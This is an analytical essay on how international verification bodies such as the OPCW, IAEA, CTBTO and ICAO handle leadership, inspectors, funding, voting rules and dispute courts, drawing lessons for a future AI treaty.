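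The OPCW's own legal adviser had gone further, arguing in an opinion that became a *Note by the Director-General* (2002) that nobody could remove the head during a term. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might, in exceptional cases, justify dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the head's defence. Bustani had also alleged that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on this because it had already decided in his favour.

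The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages. But his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had already been in office for a year, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The ruling therefore compensated him without reversing the removal that the United States had achieved. Pfirter and the next two heads each served eight years, the maximum according to Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Fernando Arias of Spain appointed next OPCW Director-General* (2017). The ruling may have protected them, or perhaps no large contributor wanted them out badly enough.

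A new treaty could list the grounds for dismissal and require a majority of all members. It should also require an independent panel to hear the case before the vote, since a judgment fifteen months later is too late to protect an investigation.

### Staff, and the right to refuse them

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (text from acts.co.za) requires the Director-General to recruit staff mainly for their efficiency, competence and integrity. Staff must be citizens of member states, and the Director-General must also consider geographical balance. These rules limit the use of jobs as favours to governments, and Mahley cited them against Bustani's alleged offer.

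Secondment is riskier because the official's career still depends on the government that lent them to the secretariat and often still pays their salary. The UN Special Commission, which inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, relied heavily on seconded experts. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports suggested it was at least partly right. When the Security Council replaced the commission that December, it required the new inspectors to be UN employees.

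Inspectors also need protection from the state they are inspecting. The chemical treaty gives them much the same immunity as diplomats and protects their papers, samples and approved equipment. However, a state has 30 days to reject a name on the OPCW's general list of inspectors. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

The IAEA's rules are looser. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement allowed this but said it seriously damaged the agency's work. He could take repeated refusals to the Board, but the Board had no quick way to overrule them. This protection failed because the state under the most suspicion could choose which specialists to exclude.

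Letting states refuse inspectors could cause more trouble in an AI agreement. Few people can tell from a data centre's records what kind of model it trained, and many of those who can have probably worked for the companies under inspection. A state could plausibly object to some of them, and a handful of refusals might leave no competent team. Drafters could cap the number of refusals and allow none after an inspection has begun.

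### Checking samples and intelligence

Under OPCW procedures, governments do not have to trust a single laboratory. Inspectors seal each sample and record everyone who handles it from collection to analysis (the chain of custody). The inspected state can keep a portion. If a sample needs off-site analysis, the Secretariat divides it between at least two designated laboratories, which must pass regular tests on samples of unknown content to keep that status. It also sends them control samples to detect false results.

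A state that disputes the result can test its own portion of the sample, and a dishonest laboratory's results would conflict with the other laboratory's. These procedures have held up better than any other protection described here. Critics of the OPCW's work in Syria mostly attacked how the samples were collected and what investigators inferred from them.

Sample collection is the weak point because inspectors often can't reach the site. The Fact-Finding Mission never visited Khan Shaykhun after the sarin attack in 2017, so it could not vouch for the early handling of samples that others had gathered. Samples from the Syrian government also showed signs of sarin, and this match was much stronger evidence than either side's samples alone.

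Laboratory tests can identify a chemical without establishing who released it, as the dispute over Ukraine shows. According to FDD (2025), an American think tank that advocates a hard line on Russia, two designated laboratories assessed samples from the Ukrainian front line. FDD says the OPCW's findings confirm that Russia used riot control agents, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare. But in November 2026 Britain was still asking for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible", in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The OPCW has a team that does this, but only for Syria.

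Intelligence from governments is harder to check because the supplier often hides the source. Early in 2003 the IAEA received letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, consulted outside experts and concluded that they were forgeries. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council in March. The agency had kept its independence, but the invasion of Iraq went ahead less than two weeks later.

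The accused state also needs a chance to check the evidence against it. When the IAEA questioned Iran about documents describing weapons research, the governments that had supplied some of them would not let the agency hand over copies. Iran called the documents fabricated. Its denial may have been false, but it could fairly complain that it had not been allowed to examine the evidence. A secretariat can reduce this problem by refusing to base a conclusion on material that it can neither corroborate nor show to the accused.

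### Inspectors who disagree: Douma

A secretariat's own staff can also come to distrust it. According to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The agreements protect states that let inspectors into their factories, but they also prevent an inspector who objects to a report from lawfully raising the objection outside the organization.

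In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma in April 2018. Two months later an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. Henderson thought it more probable that the two gas cylinders found there had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean the attack was staged.

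WikiLeaks then published a June 2018 email from another inspector, who had worked on the mission. He complained that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He said it left out how low the concentrations of chlorine compounds in the samples were and dropped a discussion of symptoms that did not seem to fit chlorine.

An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW into the leaks reported in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistle-blowers but individuals who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and the other man had left before most of the analysis. Henderson disputed this account of his role. The inquiry investigated the leaks, so it did not settle whether the dissenters were right.

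The identification team's 2023 report on Douma did address the physical evidence, and concluded that a Syrian Air Force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team had considerably more evidence than the dissenters, which makes staging unlikely, but its report does not show that managers handled the objections fairly in 2018. Because the team belonged to the same Secretariat, its findings did little to persuade people who distrusted the organisation.

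Russia took advantage of the quarrel. In October 2020 it invited Bustani to address the UN Security Council on the dissenters' behalf, and Western members voted the proposal down. They may have denied Russia a propaganda success, but they also allowed it to say that a critic had been silenced.

The chemical treaty sensibly lets inspectors on ordinary inspections attach differing observations to the final report. The mission in Syria worked under separate terms, and its published report on Douma contained no dissent. If the OPCW had published the objections in 2019 with a technical reply, the leaks would have revealed little. Drafters should give inspectors this right in every kind of investigation.

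### Paying the bills

The OPCW's annual budget is €83 million, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Each member owes an assessed share. By October 2026 the OPCW had received less than 65 per cent of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). On 23 November Dallafior told the members that about €20 million, or a quarter of the budget, was still unpaid. She had asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, TASS (2026) reported.

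In an email to staff, Dallafior mentioned the "largest payer" without naming the United States. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) cites the weapons expert Greg Koblentz, who said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share. If that was still true in late November, the United States accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, enough for roughly five weeks of a normal year.

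Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000 in November, but for specific purposes such as the Syria missions, so the money did not cover the shortfall in the general budget. *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (elbalad.news, 2026), which reported the gifts, dates the possible suspension of the OPCW's activities to January 2027, unlike the other reports.

The American motive is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* notes that US dues have sometimes arrived late because the American fiscal year starts in October and the OPCW's in January. That may explain part of the delay. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, which suggests that the calendar was not the only cause. There is no public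 evidence that Washington wanted to stop a particular investigation.

Russia openly refused to pay for the identification team. In December 2023 its foreign ministry said that Russia and several partners would continue to withhold the part of their dues that funds the team, as Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023) reported. The team still published findings in 2024 and 2026. The American arrears had no declared political aim but did far more damage, because they were large enough to affect the whole organisation, including its deployments to Syria.

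The treaty's penalty for not paying is weak. A state loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years, so a government that has been paying on time can skip most of a year's bill and still vote. Under Article VIII, members also cannot expel a state that doesn't pay. The penalty mostly affects small countries. The U.S. State Department (2024) reported that in 2023 American diplomats were urging members that had lost their votes to pay their arrears so that they could vote again.

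Flat budgets had already weakened the OPCW. At the 2021 conference, the Director-General said that a decade of inflation had eroded what the organisation could do, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Members then approved the OPCW's first two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. A two-year budget helps with planning, but it cannot force members to pay their contributions.

An AI inspectorate would probably depend heavily on the United States, which is home to several of the companies it would most need to inspect. Drafters could cap any one state's share of the budget and require a reserve worth a year's spending, paid in before the treaty's limits on AI take effect. They could also let the inspectorate charge for inspections. States with chemical weapons already have to reimburse the OPCW for verifying the destruction of their stockpiles, and fees from data centres would give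 an AI inspectorate some income that no legislature had to approve each year.

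## Choosing the seats and the voting threshold

Inspectors, however independent, report to a council of governments, and the choice of members and the voting rule can decide the case. When the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, 23 of its 35 members voted yes and 3 voted no. The referral would have failed by one vote under the OPCW's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members.

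### Who gets a seat

The IAEA's Board has two kinds of member. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also designates the most advanced member in any of eight world areas that has none of those ten. This fills 13 seats, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, a fact sheet from the American non-profit NTI. Designated members serve for a year, and the Board can designate them again without limit.

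The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five seats, Africa and Western Europe get four each, Eastern Europe gets three, and the Middle East and South Asia together get two. South East Asia and the Pacific together get one, the Far East gets one, and groups of areas share the last two.

Governments argued over this formula before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the IAEA's archives, describes a 1955 American draft that reserved ten of 16 seats for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Israel commented that no other major international organisation had "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, a leading producer of raw nuclear material, answered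 that without the producers there would be no agency. Egypt wanted any country claiming a seat on the basis of nuclear superiority to prove that superiority.

The working group settled on 23 seats. Members have since enlarged the Board, but an expansion they adopted in 1999 is still not in force, because two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it and too few have. Drafters should assume that the first seat formula they agree on will last for decades.

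The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members. Each region nominates its own candidates, and the Conference elects them for two-year terms. Western Europe and its associated states have ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. Under *Article VIII*, 16 of the 41 seats should normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, judged by internationally published data. This gives industrial powers a strong claim to a seat, but not a permanent one, and partly meets Egypt's demand for proof.

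The 51 seats on the test-ban treaty's Executive Council also go by region:

- Africa has ten, as does the group of North America and Western Europe.
- Latin America and the Caribbean has nine.
- South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East have eight.
- Eastern Europe has seven, as does the group of the Middle East and South Asia.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, each region fills some of its Council seats by criteria that include expertise in monitoring and contributions to the budget. One seat in each region goes to the state that has waited longest, with ties broken alphabetically. This makes it hard to exclude an unpopular state permanently, though in a large region its turn might take decades to come.

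The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee is much smaller, with two members from each of five regions. It reserves no seats for large chemical producers, but this matters less because the committee only makes recommendations.

### Three ways of counting

Most IAEA Board decisions need a majority of those "present and voting". Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, only yes and no votes count towards this majority, not abstentions. A tie defeats the proposal. In theory, one yes vote could carry a finding of non-compliance if everyone else abstained.

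On matters of substance, each of the two weapons-treaty councils needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

The full conferences of those two treaties combine the two approaches. They must first try for consensus and wait 24 hours before voting. A decision of substance then needs two-thirds of the yes and no votes.

| Body | Seats | Yes votes needed for a decision on compliance | Smallest group that can block it |
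|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 | More yes than no | As many noes as there are yeses, or 12 members who stay away |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | 28 | 14 |
| Test-ban Executive Council | 51 | 34, or 30 to approve an inspection | 18, or 22 for an inspection |
| Montreal Implementation Committee | 10 | It recommends, and the full Meeting decides | None, since the Meeting can act without it |

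The IAEA's figure of 12 comes from its quorum. The Board needs two-thirds of its members, or 24, present to decide anything, so 12 members could stop a vote by staying away but not by abstaining. On the three Iran votes, 16, 14 and 12 members did not vote yes, including those who did not vote at all. If they had all walked out, they could have blocked each resolution. But they would have had to break openly with the sponsors, and many abstainers were probably trying to avoid taking sides.

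### The same votes under different rules

The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It demanded information in June 2026 by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, and referred the case in September by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The table applies other bodies' rules, scaled to 35 seats, to those votes.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | June 2025 (19 yes) | June 2026 (21 yes) | September 2026 (23 yes) |
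|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority present and voting (the Board's rule) | 12, 13 and 14 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds present and voting | 15, 16 and 18 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 18 | Passes by one | Passes | Passes |
| Test-ban inspection ratio (30 of 51) | 21 | Fails by two | Passes exactly | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members (OPCW Council) | 24 | Fails by five | Fails by three | Fails by one |

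The sponsors won more than 85 per cent of the yes and no votes each time, so raising the threshold from a half to two-thirds would have changed nothing as long as the Board ignored abstentions. The resolutions would have been at risk only if abstentions had counted against them. For drafters, how abstentions count may therefore matter more than whether the threshold is a half or two-thirds.

These comparisons assume that governments would have voted the same way under another rule, which is doubtful. If an abstention had counted as a no, the sponsors would have lobbied the abstainers harder or softened the text. They could probably have won one more vote in September, but winning five more in June 2025 would have been much harder.

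A high threshold can be met. The OPCW Council's July 2020 demand to Syria needed 28 votes and got 29, with 3 against and 9 abstentions. If two of the 29 had abstained, the demand would have failed, and the later suspension of Syria's voting rights would have had no legal basis. Under the IAEA's rule, four yes votes would have been enough to pass the demand over the three noes.

When the case reached the OPCW's Conference in April 2021, the easier rule applied, which counted only yes and no votes. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021) gives the result as 87 votes to 15, or 85 per cent in favour, with 34 abstentions. But the treaty had 193 parties, and the other 57 did not register, or were unable to vote or absent when called on. A two-thirds majority of all members would have required 129 votes. In the Western group, 28 of 29 members voted yes, compared with 11 of 52 in Africa. The rule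 gives more weight to states that can afford to send a delegation and are willing to take a side.

With 87 votes in favour, opponents needed 44 noes to block the suspension, so the abstainers could have stopped it if 29 of the 34 had voted no. The Trench also warns that states in the Global South may become reluctant to vote if these disputes look like a contest between East and West. In that case, a rule that ignores abstentions would let the Conference keep making decisions, but fewer and fewer states would support each decision.

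Counting only yes and no votes keeps undecided governments from protecting a violator by default, while counting every seat ensures that a finding has wide support when it reaches the governments that must act on it. A sensible compromise is to require fewer votes for early steps than for later ones. The test-ban treaty partly does this, since its Council needs 30 votes to start an inspection and 34 for most other decisions of substance. For an AI agreement, a majority of all members seems a reasonable threshold for a finding. All three Iran resolutions would have met it, but a small group could not have passed them.

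### Reverse votes

Under a reverse vote, a step goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* uses this rule for challenge inspections. The Council has 12 hours after receiving a request to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and rejection requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41.

Suppose a government asks for an inspection of a chemical plant, and neither it nor the accused state sits on the Council. Twelve members support the inspection, 20 oppose it and 9 have no view. Under the Council's ordinary rule, the request would need 28 supporters and would fail. Under the reverse vote, opponents need 31 votes to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead even though more members oppose it than support it. Any 11 members can protect a request by not voting against it.

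The test-ban treaty uses reverse votes once an inspection has started. After the first progress report, the inspection continues unless 26 of the Council's 51 members vote to stop it. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless 34 members vote to keep it going. Both rules favour the inspectors' judgement over the Council's. However, the team needs 26 yes votes to extend the inspection by up to 70 days.

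Reverse votes make it harder for a council to block action, but a government still has to request it. No party demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, although the voting rule strongly favoured letting one go ahead. A state could also abuse the rule by sending inspectors to a rival's plant to learn its secrets. To limit this, the chemical treaty lets the inspected state shield unrelated information, and lets the Council consider charging an abusive requester for the costs.

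In an AI agreement, a reverse vote seems most useful for urgent steps, such as ordering a data centre to preserve records that its operator could delete while governments gathered votes. It is riskier for findings of breach, because states would probably give much less access to a secretariat whose accusations stood unless governments rejected them. None of the four regimes gives its secretariat that power.

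### Whether the accused may vote

Neither the IAEA's Statute nor the Board's rules of procedure stop a member from voting on its own case. An accused member can therefore vote no, which hardly matters when the sponsors lead by 20 votes but could matter when the count is close.

The chemical treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from the decision on stopping a challenge inspection. When the Council later reviews the inspectors' report, both have "the right to participate in the review process". The treaty does not specify whether this includes voting, and it has no general rule against an accused member voting on other compliance matters. The test-ban treaty clearly bars both states from voting on an inspection. But that rule covers only inspections, so a Council member could apparently vote on a complaint against it that never led to an inspection. The ozone regime bars a party from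 taking any part in adopting the recommendation on its own case.

When the threshold counts all members, taking away the accused state's vote has the same effect as a no vote. If one of the OPCW Council's 41 members sat out its own case, the Council would still need 28 yes votes, now from 40 members. The test-ban rule, which excludes both the accuser and the accused from voting, hurts the accuser more. An inspection needs 30 yes votes, so excluding the accuser removes a supporter, while excluding the accused doesn't reduce the number of yes votes. If both states sit on that treaty's Council, the request needs 30 of the remaining 49 votes, and 20 members can block it instead of 22.

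Drafters can fix this by calculating the majority from the members entitled to vote. If 39 members can vote, a two-thirds majority is 26, two fewer than the OPCW Council needs now.

### Fights over seats

A government can also try to keep a suspected violator off the council. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Council in the 2023 election, when it received 65 votes and needed 66. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine took the Eastern European seats. Russia stood again and failed in 2024, then received only 51 votes in 2025. TASS (2026) reported that Russia received 46 votes on 24 November 2026, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111.

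Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, welcomed the latest result, writing that a state that "systematically violates" the treaty "cannot oversee its implementation", according to Interfax-Ukraine. But the OPCW has not formally found Russia in breach. Its members excluded Russia through an ordinary election, which did not require them to give reasons, examine evidence or hear a defence.

The result also fits poorly with the treaty's seat formula. Every party has the right to serve on the Council by rotation, and one of the five Eastern European seats should normally go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia presumably has a strong claim to that seat, but the formula is only a guideline, and a candidate still has to win the election.

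The Montreal Protocol's dispute was over who could nominate a candidate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that the Eastern European group arrived in Nairobi in November 2025 divided and without an agreed candidate for the Implementation Committee. Kyrgyzstan complained that some members were trying to expel five Central Asian countries after more than 30 years and to stop them from nominating candidates.

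Czechia then nominated itself. Russia objected that the Meeting should elect only candidates put forward by their regional groups. Czechia's supporters pointed out that the Meeting had just accepted Kazakhstan's nomination of itself to the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund. Two dozen states backed Czechia, and the argument lasted past midnight. The parties finally agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting, which UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/21* authorised. They left all five seats open, including the four that nobody disputed.

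The extraordinary meeting took place in Bangkok on 14 July 2026. By then the Eastern European group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan had withdrawn its nomination (UNEP, *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties*, 2026). The parties elected Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway by acclamation. The delay probably did little harm, because the parties had scheduled the meeting before the committee's next session. If a regime had to judge an urgent accusation, leaving half the seats empty for more than six months could be serious.

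Drafters could prevent a repeat by keeping outgoing members in place until the parties elect their successors, and by letting undisputed candidates take their seats at once. They could also settle in advance which region each state belongs to. The test-ban treaty does this in an annex, and its Conference needs consensus for any change to the annex except adding a state.

### Keeping a suspect inside

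The argument for excluding a violator from the OPCW's Council rests on the Council's powers as well as the violator's vote. The Council supervises the Secretariat, approves its inspection arrangements with member states, and recommends the next Director-General. A violator with a seat could use these powers to weaken an investigation of itself. Its vote could also decide a close case, because 14 members can block a decision. The July 2020 demand to Syria passed with one vote to spare.

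Excluding a state before a finding also has drawbacks. A majority that can remove a state on suspicion can also remove one that is merely unpopular, and the other members then lose the chance to question it in person. Russia's four candidacies suggest that it values the seat, so losing it is a penalty. But Sybiha complains that the violations continue, which is some evidence that the penalty has not worked.

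The problem would be more severe for AI. If drafters reserved seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, the United States and China would almost certainly sit on the council, and they are the states most able to break a limit on advanced AI. Without reserved seats, either might refuse to join or leave after losing an election. A council without one of them would have little power to enforce anything against that state.

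It is probably better to give such states secure seats but take away their vote on any case against them, with the majority recalculated to match. A state should be suspended from the council only after a finding, by a vote in which it takes no part. Its allies could still protect it, but it could not vote to protect itself, and the other members would have to produce evidence before removing it.

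## Letting a court or tribunal decide

Judges, unlike the governments on a council, are meant to decide on law and evidence alone, and they publish reasons that anyone can check. But no state has to appear before an international court unless it has consented, and the main arms control treaties do not require their parties to consent.

### When a court can hear the case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has 15 judges and decides disputes only between states. Two governments can agree to bring it a particular dispute, or they may already belong to a treaty whose dispute clause gives it jurisdiction. A state can also file a general declaration accepting the Court's authority over disputes with any other state that has done the same. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has such a declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration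 in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it.

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article VI of the test-ban treaty let parties take a dispute to the ICJ only "by mutual consent", so an accused state can refuse. Under both treaties, the Conference or the Executive Council may still ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises the request, but the opinion would not be binding. In 2018, Russia claimed that the OPCW could not identify perpetrators without an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. That question would have suited this procedure well, but the members settled it by voting.

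Paragraph 22 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement is stronger. Either the state or the agency can demand binding arbitration of a dispute about the agreement. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side has not picked an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the ICJ's president to appoint one. The clause excludes disputes over a Board finding under paragraph 19 (that the agency cannot rule out diversion) and over action the Board takes on that finding. Without this exclusion, a state under suspicion could delay its case for years while inspectors could not see its nuclear material. The clause does not mention findings of non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute, so a state facing only that kind of finding might argue that arbitrators could hear a dispute over it. The Board made both findings against Iran, so Iran would have little room to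 make this argument.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed them because the Marshall Islands had not made its accusation clear enough beforehand for a legal dispute to exist. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court never decided whether Britain had broken the treaty.

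### How judges handle technical evidence

Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over a pulp mill on the river between them, relying on a 1975 river treaty that gave the ICJ jurisdiction. Both governments filed long studies of phosphorus, dioxins and algae. They had their scientists address the Court as members of their legal teams, which meant the other side could not cross-examine them. In its judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the Court said that scientists giving evidence should testify as experts or witnesses, so that the opposing party and the judges could question them.

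The judges then weighed the data themselves. Argentina had to prove its case, and the Court found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river. An algal bloom had appeared in February 2009, but Argentina had not shown that the mill's discharges caused it. The Court rejected the pollution claims by 11 votes to 3, but found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate before authorising the project. The Court treated its declaration of this breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

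In a joint dissent, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that the Court could not properly assess complex scientific evidence on its own and should have appointed experts, as Article 50 of its Statute allows. They also objected to the Court's past habit of consulting specialists privately. They called these advisers *experts fantômes* because the parties never learned what they had said and could not challenge it. The majority replied that weighing evidence is the judges' job, which is true but doesn't explain how lawyers should choose between two conflicting studies of river chemistry.

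The Court had used its own experts in its first case. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships. The Court appointed three naval officers from countries outside the dispute, and sent experts to the coast to test what a lookout could have seen. The case depended on whether Albania had known about the mines, and the experts concluded that nobody could have laid them without the Albanian coastguard noticing.

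*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows a better use of the parties' experts. Australia claimed that Japan's Antarctic whale hunt was commercial, while Japan relied on an exemption in the 1946 whaling convention that lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian scientist. All three gave written statements and then answered questions in court from both sides and the judges.

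Under questioning, Walløe acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set their sample sizes. The Court used this against the programme, which aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

The judges did not try to define science or decide whether the research was good. They asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They accepted that it could broadly be called research but found that it failed the second test:

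- Japan had given little thought to methods that did not kill whales.
- Its actual catch was far below its targets, yet it claimed that the research was still on course.
- It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme after nine years.

The Court voted 12 to 4 to order Japan to revoke the permits. Judge Owada, who dissented, thought the whaling commission's scientists should judge scientific merit.

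An AI agreement might need a similar exemption, perhaps for safety research that exceeds a limit on computing power. Companies would then have a strong incentive to describe ordinary development as research. Judges could apply the *Whaling* test without settling what counts as safety research. They would compare the stated purpose with the size of the training run, the results and the alternatives the developer considered.

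### A council that sits as a court

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air transport. Its Council grew from 36 to 40 member states in November 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad. The Council mostly deals with standards and administration, but under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, it also decides disputes between parties that negotiation has failed to settle. The states in a dispute cannot vote on it, and either side can appeal the decision to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal.

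Until 2025 the Council had ruled on preliminary objections but had never decided who was right in such a dispute. One of those rulings shows the difficulty of asking diplomats to act as judges. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to ICAO. The four states objected that the dispute was really about terrorism and interference, which ICAO had no authority to judge. The Council rejected the objection in 2018 by secret ballot and gave no reasons.

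The four states appealed. According to *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, they complained that the Council had not deliberated and had broken its own rule on giving reasons. They also complained that it had required 19 votes out of 36 to uphold their objection, when 17 should have been enough. Excluding the members who could not vote would give the lower figure. In 2020 the ICJ unanimously rejected the appeal. It held that a dispute's political background does not deprive the Council of jurisdiction, and that a state cannot avoid that jurisdiction by the way it frames its defence. It found no fundamental unfairness in the procedure, but told the Council that future decisions should contain reasons.

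On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a complaint against Russia at ICAO in March 2022. Russia took part until June 2024, then withdrew and said it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

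After written submissions and hearings over several sessions, the Council voted on 12 May 2025 that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", as ICAO announced. It found a breach of Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council met the ICJ's request for reasons by adopting and issuing them in writing on 30 June, seven weeks after the vote.

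The Council also ordered the three governments to begin good-faith negotiations immediately on "full reparation", according to a Dutch statement, *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2025). The Council did not set an amount.

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, its first case there as an applicant. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, lists Russia's main arguments. Russia says that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. If that argument fails, Russia disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers.

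Russia's first argument relies on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?* (Pezzano, 2026) quotes the Council's answer that force consistent with the UN Charter, or operations consistent with the laws of war, do not violate Article 3 *bis*, which implies that unlawful force can. Pezzano argues that a state that starts a war should not be able to use the exception, but he concedes that this would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The 2020 judgment weakens Russia's claim that the Council could not hear the case, since Article 89 is part of the treaty the Council has to interpret. Whether Russia has read the article correctly is a separate and harder question. Drafters who include a national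 security exception in an AI treaty should state who decides whether it applies.

Russia's complaint about the judges deserves more weight. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a foreign ministry spokeswoman says that Council members represent states and are not independent judges, and that they adopted other countries' investigation instead of making their own. The first point is true, and the treaty was written that way. The Council's procedure also matters more here than it did in Qatar's case. That case was about jurisdiction, a legal question the ICJ could answer for itself, so a careless Council vote did little harm. In the MH17 case, the Council had to find who supplied and fired a missile, and the ICJ has to decide how far to trust that finding.

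On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges sit as individuals, also unanimously held Russia responsible for the attack, according to the Dutch government's *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. The court and the Council probably drew on much of the same investigation, so their agreement does not amount to two independent inquiries, but it does suggest that the Council's verdict was not just a product of its members' politics.

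Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal in a case like this suspends the Council's decision. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026. In RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department expected written replies from Australia and the Netherlands, and then a long oral stage. By November, according to the ministry in Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), the Council's decision was "frozen" and the case had reached the merits. Russia therefore owes nothing under the Council's order until the ICJ rules, which will be more than twelve years after the attack.

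### Individuals who vote in two groups

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. Its parties created a compliance committee with a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which ruled on whether those countries had met their targets and reporting duties. The parties elected the enforcement branch's ten members, who needed legal experience and served as individuals. Five came from the UN's regional groups, one from the small island states, two from industrialised countries and two from developing ones.

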